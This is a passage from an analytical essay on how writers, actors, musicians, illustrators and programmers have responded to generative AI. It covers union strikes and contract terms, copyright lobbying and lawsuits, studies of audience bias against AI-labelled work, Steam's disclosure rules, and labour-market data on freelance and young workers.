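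The theory works less well for online protest and lawsuits. Thousands of artists filled ArtStation with anti-AI placards with almost no organisation, because posting a picture takes little effort. Class actions don't require the people affected to organise either, since a law firm that expects a share of the damages has a large stake in the case. Strikes and lobbying are a better test because they take a lot of time and money.

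### The strikes of 2023 to 2025

The Writers Guild of America bargains for about 11,500 film and television writers. The studios and streaming companies bargain through a single association. In spring 2023 the Guild proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, treating AI text as source material, or training AI on members' scripts. By the Guild's account, the studios rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. The writers walked out on 2 May, mainly over streaming pay and shrinking writing teams.

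SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, joined them on 14 July. Its negotiators said the studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and reuse the scans for ever. The studios denied this. A year later the union's video game performers began a strike that lasted much longer.

| Dispute | Length of strike | Main terms on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild, film and television, 2023 | 148 days | AI text can't reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios can't make writers use AI, and must tell them when material they hand over is AI-generated |
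| SAG-AFTRA, film and television, 2023 | 118 days | Consent and pay for digital replicas. Notice to the union when a studio uses a synthetic performer |
| SAG-AFTRA, video games, 2024–25 | About 320 days | Consent and disclosure for digital replicas. Performers can suspend consent during a strike |

Under the source material clause in the writers' 2023 contract, a studio that gives a writer an AI draft must pay and credit the writer as if the draft didn't exist. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, so without the clause a studio could have a chatbot produce a bad draft and then hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. A writer who adapts someone else's story also usually gets a smaller credit, which lowers later payments.

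The Guild's contract lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, and lets studios experiment with it. The Guild also won minimum sizes for writing teams, which may well protect more jobs than the AI clauses do.

The actors' contract treats replicas differently according to how the studio makes them. If an actor is scanned for a film, the studio must give a reasonably specific description of the planned use, get the actor's consent, and pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. If the studio builds a replica from existing footage, it must get consent and negotiate a fee. If it invents a wholly synthetic character, it must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but the union has no veto.

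About 78 per cent of the actors who voted approved the contract. Some opponents thought the consent rules were weak because a studio can ask for consent when it offers the job, and an unknown actor who refuses may lose the part.

In the video game dispute, both sides accepted that voice actors should have some protection, but they disagreed about performers whose movements a company records and turns into animation. The union said the companies wanted to treat some of that work as mere data, which would have excluded those performers from the AI rules. The performers ended their strike in June 2025. In July, 95 per cent of those who voted approved the contract, which immediately raised pay by about 15 per cent.

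Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, which prevents a game company from using their replicas to keep producing dialogue.

The writers' and actors' film and television contracts both ran out in 2026, and this time neither union went on strike. The Writers Guild agreed a new contract in April and SAG-AFTRA in May, each for four years instead of the usual three. The 2023 protections continue, but neither union obtained a ban on training. The longer term suits the studios, which want to plan without the risk of a strike, but it commits the unions until 2030 to terms on a technology that changes every few months.

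### What the clauses leave out

In its 2023 contract, the Writers Guild gave up its demand for a ban on training AI on members' scripts. The contract only records that the two sides disagree about training, and the Guild reserves the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

The studios had good reason to refuse a ban on training. They own the scripts and films, and may want to train models on them or sell others the right to do so. A rule about training could affect a studio's whole archive, while one about replicas affects its dealings with one actor at a time.

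The contracts also bind only the companies that signed them, and OpenAI, Midjourney and the other developers did not. If an AI company copies a film, the studio that owns it can sue but the screenwriter generally can't. In December 2024 the Writers Guild wrote to the studios to complain that they had done nothing about the copying of its members' work. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney six months later, but any damages will go to the studios.

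In December 2025, Disney licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI for use in its video generator. The deal excluded actors' faces and voices. Contracts and statutes protecting performers would have made those hard to include. The Writers Guild had no such protection for scripts, and complained that Disney appeared to be approving the theft of its members' work.

### Freelancers who may not bargain together

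Most illustrators and translators work for themselves, and American competition law treats them as small businesses. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on prices. Later laws exempt employees who bargain through a union, but not freelancers. If 500 illustrators agreed to refuse every job that lacked a particular fee and an AI clause, their customers could accuse them of an illegal boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a similar boycott by private lawyers in Washington, who had refused new cases defending poor clients until the government raised its fixed fee.

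Screenwriters can bargain collectively because they work as employees, but this also means the studio owns the copyright in their scripts. Novelists and freelance illustrators usually keep their copyright but have no right to bargain collectively. The Graphic Artists Guild can publish a handbook of typical prices and lobby lawmakers, but it can't negotiate a minimum fee for freelance illustration.

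Other countries have loosened these rules. Irish voice-over actors lost their collectively agreed rates in 2004, when the competition authority objected that they were self-employed. In 2017 the Irish parliament exempted voice-over actors, session musicians and freelance journalists by name, but not illustrators or translators. The European Commission has said since 2022 that it won't act against self-employed people who work alone and bargain collectively with much larger customers. German copyright law lets authors' associations agree pay rules with publishers, and literary translators there have done so.

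Even if illustrators were allowed to bargain collectively, they would have trouble finding somebody to bargain with, because they sell to thousands of customers, from game companies to parents who want a birthday card. A customer they boycotted could hire another illustrator or use an image generator. Hollywood's writers, by contrast, bargain with one association of studios, and television production stops soon after they stop work.

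Artists with jobs at animation studios do have a union, but it won less than the actors' union did. The Animation Guild accepted a contract at the end of 2024 without striking. The contract gave members notice and consultation about AI but didn't stop studios from using it to replace them, and some members of the negotiating committee opposed the deal for that reason. The poor job market for animators probably weakened the union's position.

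Competition law doesn't prevent freelancers from lobbying or going to court. In the United States, concept artists crowdfunded a lobbyist in Washington, a clear case of Olson's problem, since artists who gave nothing would benefit equally. The American Literary Translators Association filed one of the outside briefs in the case against OpenAI. According to Copyhype, the association's director compared a literary translation to a cover version of a song and asked for translators to count as authors in their own right.

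### Why so few programmers belong to a union

Programmers with ordinary jobs face no such legal obstacle, but in the United States only a few per cent of them belong to a union, compared with about one in ten of all employees. Pay has been high, and programmers who disliked an employer could usually find another, so changing jobs got better results than organising colleagues.

A union couldn't have done much about training either. AI developers trained code generators mainly on public projects whose contributors worked for many employers or for none, so no single company could have made promises to all of them.

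A union can do more about how an employer uses AI at work. In December 2023 about 300 staff at the game company ZeniMax, most of them testers, got its owner, Microsoft, to agree to notify their union when AI might affect their work. The gain is small, but it suggests that software workers lack AI clauses in their contracts more because they lack unions than because of anything peculiar to code.

### The fight over copyright exceptions

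In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception that would let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owner had opted out. The silent album described earlier was part of the campaign against it. Newspapers printed the same protest on their front pages, and Elton John, Paul McCartney and hundreds of others signed an open letter. Most respondents to the government's online questionnaire chose to require every AI company to have a licence, and only 3 per cent chose the government's plan.

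The House of Lords then repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose what they had trained on. Ministers used their majority in the Commons to remove the requirement and promised reports instead. By the time the main report appeared in March 2026, the government no longer had a preferred option. Creators had stopped the exception, at least for now, but hadn't obtained the disclosure rule they wanted.

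Rights holders in Australia seemed to have won more easily. In August 2025 the government's economic advisory body, the Productivity Commission, raised the idea of a copyright exception for text and data mining, and in October the attorney-general ruled it out. But an article quoted by Copyhype in November 2026, plainly written from the rights holders' side, complained of a "shocking and disturbing reversal" by a government that now seemed to favour AI companies. Ministers can reverse a decision won by lobbying, whereas a union contract is binding for its whole term.

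In the European Union, AI companies can already rely on an exception for text and data mining, so creators have had to ask for new rights. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported on 17 November that Germany, Spain, Poland, Austria, Cyprus, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia wanted the European Commission to propose legislation. When the EU's culture ministers met in Brussels three days later, the number had reached fifteen and included France, according to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026).

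These governments want AI companies to pay creators fairly and be more open about training data, while keeping lawful access to protected works. As Hesse pointed out, the initiative creates no new duties, because the Commission must first propose a law.

In early December, thirteen governments made a more specific request, asking the Commission to consider a statutory right to payment for creators whose works are used in developing AI, according to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026). Germany again led the group, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported. Under such a right, a developer typically owes money whether or not it has negotiated with each creator, and a collecting society can claim it on everyone's behalf. That would help the people Olson expected to lose out, but it would do less for creators who want to refuse the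 use of their work altogether.

The Deutscher Kulturrat, the umbrella organisation for Germany's cultural associations, prefers to start with licences on fair terms and suggests examining a statutory payment for outputs as an addition. It also wants the law to presume that an AI company used a work unless the company can show otherwise, an idea the European Parliament took up in a resolution of March 2026. Under that presumption, creators would no longer need a leaked dataset or a distorted watermark to prove that a company had copied their work.

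According to the Council of the EU (2026), the European Commission was reviewing copyright law, planned a public consultation for summer 2026, and expected to present an AI strategy for the cultural sector in the first quarter of 2027.

Trade bodies have also put pressure on companies directly. In October 2026 Meta delayed new commercial terms while publishers' associations in several countries were objecting to them, according to another article that Copyhype quoted. The News/Media Alliance had accused Meta of abusing its market power. It is hard to say whether their objections caused the delay, but a local newspaper acting alone could not have got Meta's attention.

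### Unions and employers on the same side

At the end of October 2026, SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians and the two branches of the Writers Guild filed a joint brief in the merged case against OpenAI, asking the judge not to treat AI training as fair use. They argued that the harm falls on "the countless professionals behind the work" as well as on the news companies that are suing (Phillips, *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*).

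The unions said they were defending more than 250,000 entertainment and media workers (Fischer, 2026, *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft*). Record companies' associations and talent agencies took the same side. Madonna, Anne Hathaway and Bette Midler, whose case against Ford for imitating her voice is still one of the main precedents, supported another brief. The agency WME wrote that AI companies should be able to use creative work but should license it.

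Fischer observed that these groups can back the case even if they have no incentive or need to sue. That is close to Olson's point about small contributions. Unions can join in cheaply because a brief costs far less than the millions The New York Times has spent on litigation. Their members also seldom own the copyrights, so a supporting brief is the most that many of them could manage.

Writers' organisations don't all agree on the market dilution theory. The Authors Alliance filed a brief against it, because authors also depend on being free to build on older works. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes the Alliance's warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it".

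The unions and their members' employers both want AI companies to need permission, but they disagree about who should receive the money. Musicians have already taken that disagreement to court.

### Musicians against the record companies

The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner in New York on 5 June 2026 over the licences that ended some of the labels' lawsuits against Suno and Udio. The union represents 70,000 professional musicians, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* (2026). Many play on other people's records for a session fee. Universal promised payments to artists who opted in to Udio's service, but the union says the musicians who played on the licensed recordings have received nothing.

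Warner argued that its parent company was the wrong defendant, so in July the union sued the labels Warner Records and Atlantic instead, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. The claim concerns the union's contract with the record companies, particularly a section on "new use", and not copyright, which session players rarely own.

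That section applies when a company uses a recording made since 1954 "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". The company must pay the musicians what they would have earned by recording it for that purpose. If a label puts an old record in a film, for example, the musicians should get what the union's film contract would have paid them to record it for the film. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) traces such clauses back to the 1940s. The company must also tell the union which recordings it has licensed, who played on them, and who received them.

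The union argues that training a music generator is a new use, and that the contract covers thousands of the licensed recordings. It also points to the labels' warning, when they sued Suno, that AI tracks could end up "overrunning the market for human-made sound recordings". The union says the labels then licensed the same companies to do what the labels themselves had warned about.

In August, the labels asked Judge Edgardo Ramos to dismiss the case. They argued that the new-use clause sets no payment scale for AI, so the union should negotiate one instead of suing (Houghton, 2026, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*). The objection is reasonable because the union has no contract for making AI training data that could supply a rate. But the duty to name the licensed recordings doesn't depend on a rate, so that part of the union's case looks stronger.

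When the union sued, Universal said it wanted to settle the matter in negotiations, while Warner said it was "disappointed", according to Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026). If Ramos lets the case continue, the labels may have to disclose the licences. If he dismisses it, Houghton expects that the union will have to start from scratch on AI payments at its next contract talks. The union would then be asking for a share of deals that the labels had already signed.

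### Did the unions cause the gains?

Strong unions tend to exist in strong industries. Hollywood's unions developed in an industry with a few large, profitable employers who bargain together, and the studios' wealth may explain why writers and actors got good terms. The studios also have lawyers and lobbyists who defend copyright whatever the unions do.

The 2023 strike is the best evidence that the Writers Guild made a difference. The studios began by offering writers annual meetings on technology. After a 148-day strike, with actors also on strike for ten of those weeks, they accepted rules on pay, credit and disclosure. The studios were no richer in September than in May and owned the same copyrights, but the strikes had made it more expensive to refuse the writers' demands.

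Microsoft and Google are larger and richer than any film studio, but programmers have almost no contract terms on AI. Workers in a rich industry don't get AI protections unless somebody bargains for them, and the biggest employers in software also sell the code generators.

The unions deserve less credit for holding off copyright exceptions. In Britain, newspapers, record companies and famous musicians wanted the same outcome as the performers' and musicians' unions, and nobody can say how the campaign would have gone if any one of them had stayed out. Credit for the digital replica statutes is also hard to divide, because record companies and actors both asked for them.

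Music is the hardest test because the union's interests and the labels' have diverged. The industry is highly concentrated and has had a musicians' union for more than a century. Its largest companies have licensed their catalogues to AI developers, but the union says session musicians have so far received no share of the licensing money.

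## Does it matter whether the public can see the output?

Creators who have no union can still hope that customers will take their side. Customers have done that for illustrators far more often than for programmers, perhaps simply because people can see a picture. The explanation has four steps:

1. People come across something that an AI system made.
2. They recognise it as AI work, or somebody tells them.
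3. They think less of it, because it seems worse or because it seems unfair to the people it replaces.
4. They complain to the seller or stop buying.

Code would be the first kind of output to rule out, because the public doesn't see it. Someone who opens a banking app sees buttons and balances, and can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the code behind them.

Researchers have tested how well people recognise AI work and how much lower they rate it. Video games are a rough test of the whole explanation, because a single game contains pictures, music, text, voices and code.

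### Can people recognise AI work?

People usually can't reliably tell AI pictures from human ones. In 2024 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten tried to sort 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 made with AI. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median person got 60 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The organiser had left out AI pictures with obvious faults, such as malformed hands, so people may do better with the pictures they meet online.

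People who disliked AI art were only slightly better at recognising it. Those with the lowest opinion of it got 64 per cent right, and its keenest admirers got 60 per cent. People were also 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Among those who most disliked AI art, 37 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it.

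Listeners also struggle to tell AI-made music from human music. In an Ipsos survey reported by the streaming service Deezer (2025), 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks, and 97 per cent failed to sort them correctly. Two were AI-made rock clips and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). If one wrong answer counted as failure, someone guessing at random would fail seven times in eight, so the result is less striking than it sounds. Deezer also promotes its own software for detecting AI songs, so it gains from showing that listeners need help. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) used a better design, in which listeners heard many pairs of songs, one human and one AI-made. It similarly found that people did no better than guessing when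 the pairs were random.

In 2025 a band called The Velvet Sundown gained about a million monthly listeners on Spotify before people found out that its music was synthetic, according to The Jerusalem Post. Those listeners did not object until they were told. To react, people therefore need to see or hear an output and also to learn that it is synthetic from a label, a leak or a visible mistake. Pictures and songs produce those signs more often than software does.

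### What an AI label does to a story, a picture or a song

Experimenters can isolate the effect of a label by showing everyone the same work and telling only some of them that AI made it. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, gave 1,383 Americans short pieces written by ChatGPT. Those who knew the source rated the pieces about the same as those who thought a human wrote them. In a second experiment with 1,342 people, the label slightly lowered ratings of poems, mainly those in the first person.

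The poem experiment was the first of 16, with 27,491 participants in all, that the three researchers published as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. In later experiments, the AI label lowered ratings of prose too. Across all 16, it lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Telling readers that a person had written the piece with AI's help didn't reliably remove the penalty.

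*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) seems to contradict this, since it found no reliable penalty when two very short stories carried an AI's name. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human author's name and 4.52 with an AI's. That drop of about 4 per cent is close to the average in the larger project, but the experiment, with only 254 participants, was too small to detect it. Stories with no author's name scored lowest of all, which a simple dislike of AI doesn't explain.

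The label had a much larger effect on how hard people thought the author had worked. Participants guessed that a story took about two and a half hours to write if it had a human's name on it and six minutes if it had an AI's. People who imagined more effort also enjoyed the story more.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many studies, found that knowing AI was involved in making a picture had a small negative effect on how people perceived and felt about it, and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they found in it. De Rooij told PsyPost (*Bias against AI art is so deep*) that the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies and still needed testing in places such as museums.

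The results for music are mixed. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, list several studies that found no consistent bias. In another, the AI label hurt classical excerpts but not electronic ones. In their own experiment, they played AI-made tracks to 178 people. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks, and asked a third to guess. Listeners' general attitude to AI best predicted how much they liked the music.

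A fall of a few per cent in average ratings would not start a boycott, but an average can hide a small group with strong views. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label, while the label made little difference to people who liked AI. People who dislike AI can start a protest on their own if they are loud enough.

### Programmers who can see the code

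The public rarely reads source code, but programmers read it every day when they review one another's work. If visibility matters, programmers should rate code lower when it is labelled as AI-generated, as readers do with stories.

In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of Python, and those told that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower. The average rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, according to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025). It fell by 0.83 when the supposed author was a woman, which implies a drop of only about 0.4 for men.

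Psychologists compare experiments by dividing the gap between two groups by the normal spread of the ratings, which here gives 0.31. If we picked one rating from each group at random, the author who hadn't used AI would have the higher rating about 59 times in 100. The same measure was between 0.14 and 0.18 in the early experiment on poems, so engineers were at least as hard on a colleague who used AI as readers were on an AI poet, although the engineers were rating a person and the readers a text.

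Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, then repeated the test with 447 engineers at Microsoft. Each reviewed four pieces of code with a note saying whether the author had used AI and was junior or senior. Disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to the ratings, but labelling the author as junior lowered them. Almost 98 per cent of these engineers used AI to write code. That fits the earlier experiment, in which the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

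This result calls for caution because Microsoft, which employs most of the researchers, sells a coding assistant. The researchers also didn't check whether each participant had noticed the AI note, so the penalty may be missing partly because some participants overlooked the note. By contrast, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which 64.9 per cent of code reviewers said they initially trusted a proposed change less if AI had written it.

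Programmers' doubts about AI code seem to be mostly about whether it works, which they can settle by testing. According to the abstract in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School distinguish objections to a technology's performance, which fade as it improves, from objections of principle, which persist. Programmers' doubts look like objections to performance. An illustrator's fans may object on principle, in which case a better image generator would make them angrier.

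### Six fingers and a Steam label

Valve owns Steam, the biggest online shop for PC games. Since 2024 it has made studios declare their use of generative AI, and customers can read the declarations on each game's page. Players have also caught some studios that had not declared their use of AI.

| Game | What the studio used AI for | Could players see it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* | Some artwork; players suspected a zombie Santa with six fingers | Yes | Complaints, then a declaration on Steam in 2025 |
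| *Jurassic World Evolution 3* | Portraits of scientists | Yes | The studio removed them before release |
| *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* | Temporary background textures | Briefly, until the studio replaced them | The Indie Game Awards withdrew its prizes |
| *Divinity* | Exploring ideas for early concept art | No | The studio promised to stop using AI for concept art |
| *Tomb Raider* remake | Some development work | No, according to the studio | Uproar over the declaration |

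It is hard to find a game that players have boycotted over AI-written code alone. Players may not have known which games used it. The old version of Valve's *Content Survey*, the form that studios fill in, asked about AI use in "art/code/sound", but studios described that use in their own words and may have left the code out.

In January 2026 Valve changed Steam's AI disclosure form. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, studios now have to declare AI content made in advance only if it appears in their marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". They must still declare anything that AI generates while the game is running, but tools that help programmers write code are exempt. These rules almost exactly match the visibility explanation, but Valve may have had another reason for them. In the passage quoted by GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while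 keeping generative content disclosure intact*, the company notes that many development tools now come with AI built in. If studios had to disclose using those tools, nearly every game would carry the label, and it would not help customers tell games apart.

A reader commenting on GamingOnLinux's *Valve tweak Steam AI disclosure form for developers* (2026) offered both explanations and disliked the result either way. The commenter, whose code had "very likely" been used to train AI, called it hypocritical to protect "poor artists" but not coders. In a survey reported in PC Gamer's *Major industry survey*, 88.4 per cent of games workers favoured a broader rule, saying studios should have to declare any use of generative AI.

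Players' protests have changed what some studios do, but it is less clear that they hurt sales. GamesRadar, which covered the new form in *Valve softens Steam AI disclosure* (McGlynn, 2026), has put the earnings of games that openly use generative AI, including *Black Ops 6*, at $660 million. Nobody knows what those games would have earned without generative AI. The publisher of a big annual shooter can probably ignore complaints that would hurt a studio dependent on players' goodwill.

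### Why artists got angry before writers

Another account of visibility concerns the creators. In early 2023, a writer on AI tried to explain why artists were furious about generators while fellow writers seemed oddly calm, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Generative AI Angers Artists but Not Writers*.

According to the essay, anyone can spot a Cubist influence in a picture at a glance, but only a practised reader recognises a Hemingway sentence, so artists see at once when their style has been copied. It also argues that people forgive small errors more easily in pictures than in text. A slightly odd shadow doesn't spoil an illustration the way a misspelt word or an invented fact spoils an article.

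The essay's main example is Hollie Mengert, an illustrator whose drawings a student used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. She didn't recognise herself in the imitations, but the writer answered that her customers might not notice the difference, or might not care. One reader added that people can take in dozens of AI pictures in the time it takes to read one ChatGPT article, which makes the volume of AI pictures seem larger.

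At the time, artists had just sued Stability AI, and no novelist had sued an AI company. But text generators later drew far more lawsuits than image generators did, even though style was no easier to see in prose than before.

The claim about errors is weak for short pieces. Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them. The participants rated poems by ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, above those by poets including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. Readers may still be harder to fool with a novel.

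The essay therefore explains who protested first better than it explains who protested most. Visible copying gave artists an early warning. The later lawsuits in other fields came from owners who had evidence of copying in training and didn't need the public to notice anything.

### Do people object only where they expect a person?

People may object when a machine makes something they expect to come from somebody's life, such as a love poem, whether or not they ever see the result. Few people expect to learn anything about a programmer from a banking app. On this view, players ignore AI code in a game because they don't regard code as personal, and they would still ignore it if they could see every line.

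Code in games doesn't help us decide which account is right, because it is both hidden and impersonal. Concept art is more useful because it is personal work that customers never see in the finished product. Players still objected when the makers of *Divinity* said they were using AI in its early stages. The *Tomb Raider* case is similar. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks* points out that Valve's new rule didn't require a declaration if people had made all the final content. Players were reacting to news about how the studio worked, not to a picture that had revealed it. That counts against a strict version of the visibility account, although they may have been thinking of artists' jobs rather than self-expression.

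Experiments give the personal-expression account less support than we might expect. Raj, Berg and Seamans looked for the kinds of writing that an AI label hurts most. In one test, reported in their *Online Appendix*, the label lowered ratings of stories about aliens less than ratings of stories about humans, as the account predicts, but the difference did not replicate. In another, they asked some of 3,590 people to judge a story's artistry and others to judge its quality and coherence. The label lowered ratings by about as much in both groups. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) found a penalty for argumentative essays as well as for creative stories.

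*Descriptive Statistics*, a broader meta-analysis, pooled 440 results from 172 studies of how people respond to AI. The average penalty was 0.21, compared with the engineers' 0.31 on the same scale. It was 0.26 for subjective tasks and 0.19 for objective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the studies weren't about art, and the newest is from 2023, so they are a weak guide to current reactions.

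The best evidence for the account is that people seem to object to AI in stories and in code for different reasons, even when the size of the penalty is similar. In the 16 writing experiments, the label lowered ratings largely because it made the work seem less authentic. Stammer and colleagues also cite a study that found a bias against AI tunes among Irish folk musicians, who value tradition highly. The engineers, by contrast, marked down a colleague's competence.

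Visibility probably explains where the public complains better than personal expression does. But personal expression is probably the better explanation for why complaints about art don't fade with use, while those about code have begun to fade. A fair test would be to tell players about AI-written code as prominently as AI art and see whether they minded. Steam's old form could have provided that test if studios had filled it in fully, but Valve's exemption for coding tools makes it much less likely now.

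## Does protest follow lost work and income?

Nearly four years of economic data fit poorly with the idea that people simply protest when they lose work to AI. Programmers who lose their jobs to AI can't ignore it the way players can ignore AI-written code in a game. But if lost work explained the protests, programmers would have kept quiet because their jobs were safe, and illustrators would have protested because theirs weren't.

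### Replacing a worker and helping one

AI replaces a worker when a customer uses its output instead of the worker's, and assists a worker who uses it to produce more. A café owner who generates a picture for the menu has replaced an illustrator, while an illustrator who uses the same generator to try out backgrounds may finish a commission sooner.

AI assistance can still reduce the amount of work. Suppose a web designer charges $50 an hour, spends 40 hours on each website and builds ten a year. If AI halves the time, the price of a website at the same hourly rate falls from $2,000 to $1,000, and the designer needs 20 customers to fill the same 400 hours. If the lower price attracts 30 customers, the work grows by half, but if it attracts only 12, the work shrinks by 40 per cent. Lower prices will probably create more extra work in software than in logo design, because many businesses want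 more software than they can afford and few want a second logo.

AI's effect on work also depends on how good the tool is. *AI and Jobs* (2023) argues that each occupation has an inflection point, before which improvements in AI help workers and after which they harm them. The paper compared freelance markets that ChatGPT affected with others, week by week, and found that completed jobs fell in business writing and rose in game development. Its estimates, -0.276 and 0.158, mean a fall of about 24 per cent and a rise of about 17 per cent if they use the usual logarithmic scale.

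The same person can use generative AI and see it replacing work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of these, 21 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers, and 13 did both. One graphic designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could make one in 15 minutes.

### Freelance jobs before and after ChatGPT

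Most of the early evidence comes from websites where customers hire freelancers for short jobs. According to Brookings, economists like this data because customers can stop hiring freelancers overnight. Employment contracts adjust slowly and bundle many tasks together, so early effects may not appear in ordinary job statistics.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) compared job posts for work that AI could largely do with posts for more manual work. The Decoder reports that the study used 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, posts for writing fell by about 30 per cent relative to manual work, and posts for software and web development by about 21 per cent. After the image generators appeared, posts for image work fell by 17 per cent.

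These are the only figures that put writing, code and images on one scale, so the comparison group matters. That group included video and audio services, so we can't use the study to tell whether voice actors lost work. Software companies were also cutting costs in late 2022 as interest rates rose, so some of the fall in programming posts probably wasn't caused by AI.

Hui and colleagues found much smaller declines in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). They followed individual freelancers on Upwork, a large hiring site, and compared those in the most affected occupations with the rest. The affected freelancers' monthly jobs fell by about 2 per cent and their earnings by about 5 per cent. Freelancers with the best records did no better than others, and may have done worse.

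Both studies can be right. Demirci and colleagues counted new job posts, whereas Hui and colleagues counted the work that particular people obtained, and a copywriter who loses one kind of job may pick up another. Lost earnings are the better measure of whether someone has a reason to protest. The average loss of 5 per cent is modest, but it covers only the first months, when the tools were much weaker.

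Later data suggest that writers continued to lose work. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), which uses Upwork data, job posts for content writing fell over two years at more than twice the rate of job posts overall. Demand for video editing and animation seemed more likely to last. This comparison does not test whether AI caused the trends.

The effect on programmers depended on their skill. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand for skilled freelancers rose in fields such as machine learning, while demand for novices fell. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that ChatGPT let programmers take on kinds of programming they hadn't done before. This helped those who branched out but gave everyone else more competitors.

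### Young programmers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how far language models could help with or take over their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed groups about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

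The shortfall covers many kinds of office jobs, and it remains when the economists leave out computer occupations. An earlier version of the study found a 20 per cent fall for software developers aged 22 to 25 between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a newsletter by Sivan.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap between exposed and other occupations, and some of that gap began before ChatGPT. In one calculation, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and home working as well left 8 points, which could be chance. But AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

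The decline looks milder in government surveys. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar relative decline in a national household survey, but the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) attributes part of such relative declines to the comparison group, because young people's employment held up in healthcare and other in-person services.

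In the payroll data, employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. A 22-year-old who never gets a first programming job may be worse off than an illustrator who loses one client, but can't point to a company that caused the harm.

### Illustrators, musicians and voice actors

Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reported that the United States had lost more than 200,000 creative and media jobs since ChatGPT's release. The headline attributes the losses to AI, but the official statistics behind the figure don't show what caused them. Axios (2026) gave other reasons for losses in film and music, including the end of the streaming boom, company mergers and production moving abroad.

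Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) tries to separate AI's effect from other causes of job loss in California, which lost about 114,000 creative jobs, or 14 per cent, between late 2022 and 2025. If AI were responsible, the occupations whose work it can most easily do should have shrunk fastest. Instead, writers, artists and software developers gained jobs, while actors and dancers lost them. *Creative Disruption* attributes the losses to high costs in California and changes in the industry. Its test is reasonable for salaried jobs but may miss lost freelance work, because a company can keep its staff artist and still stop commissioning freelancers.

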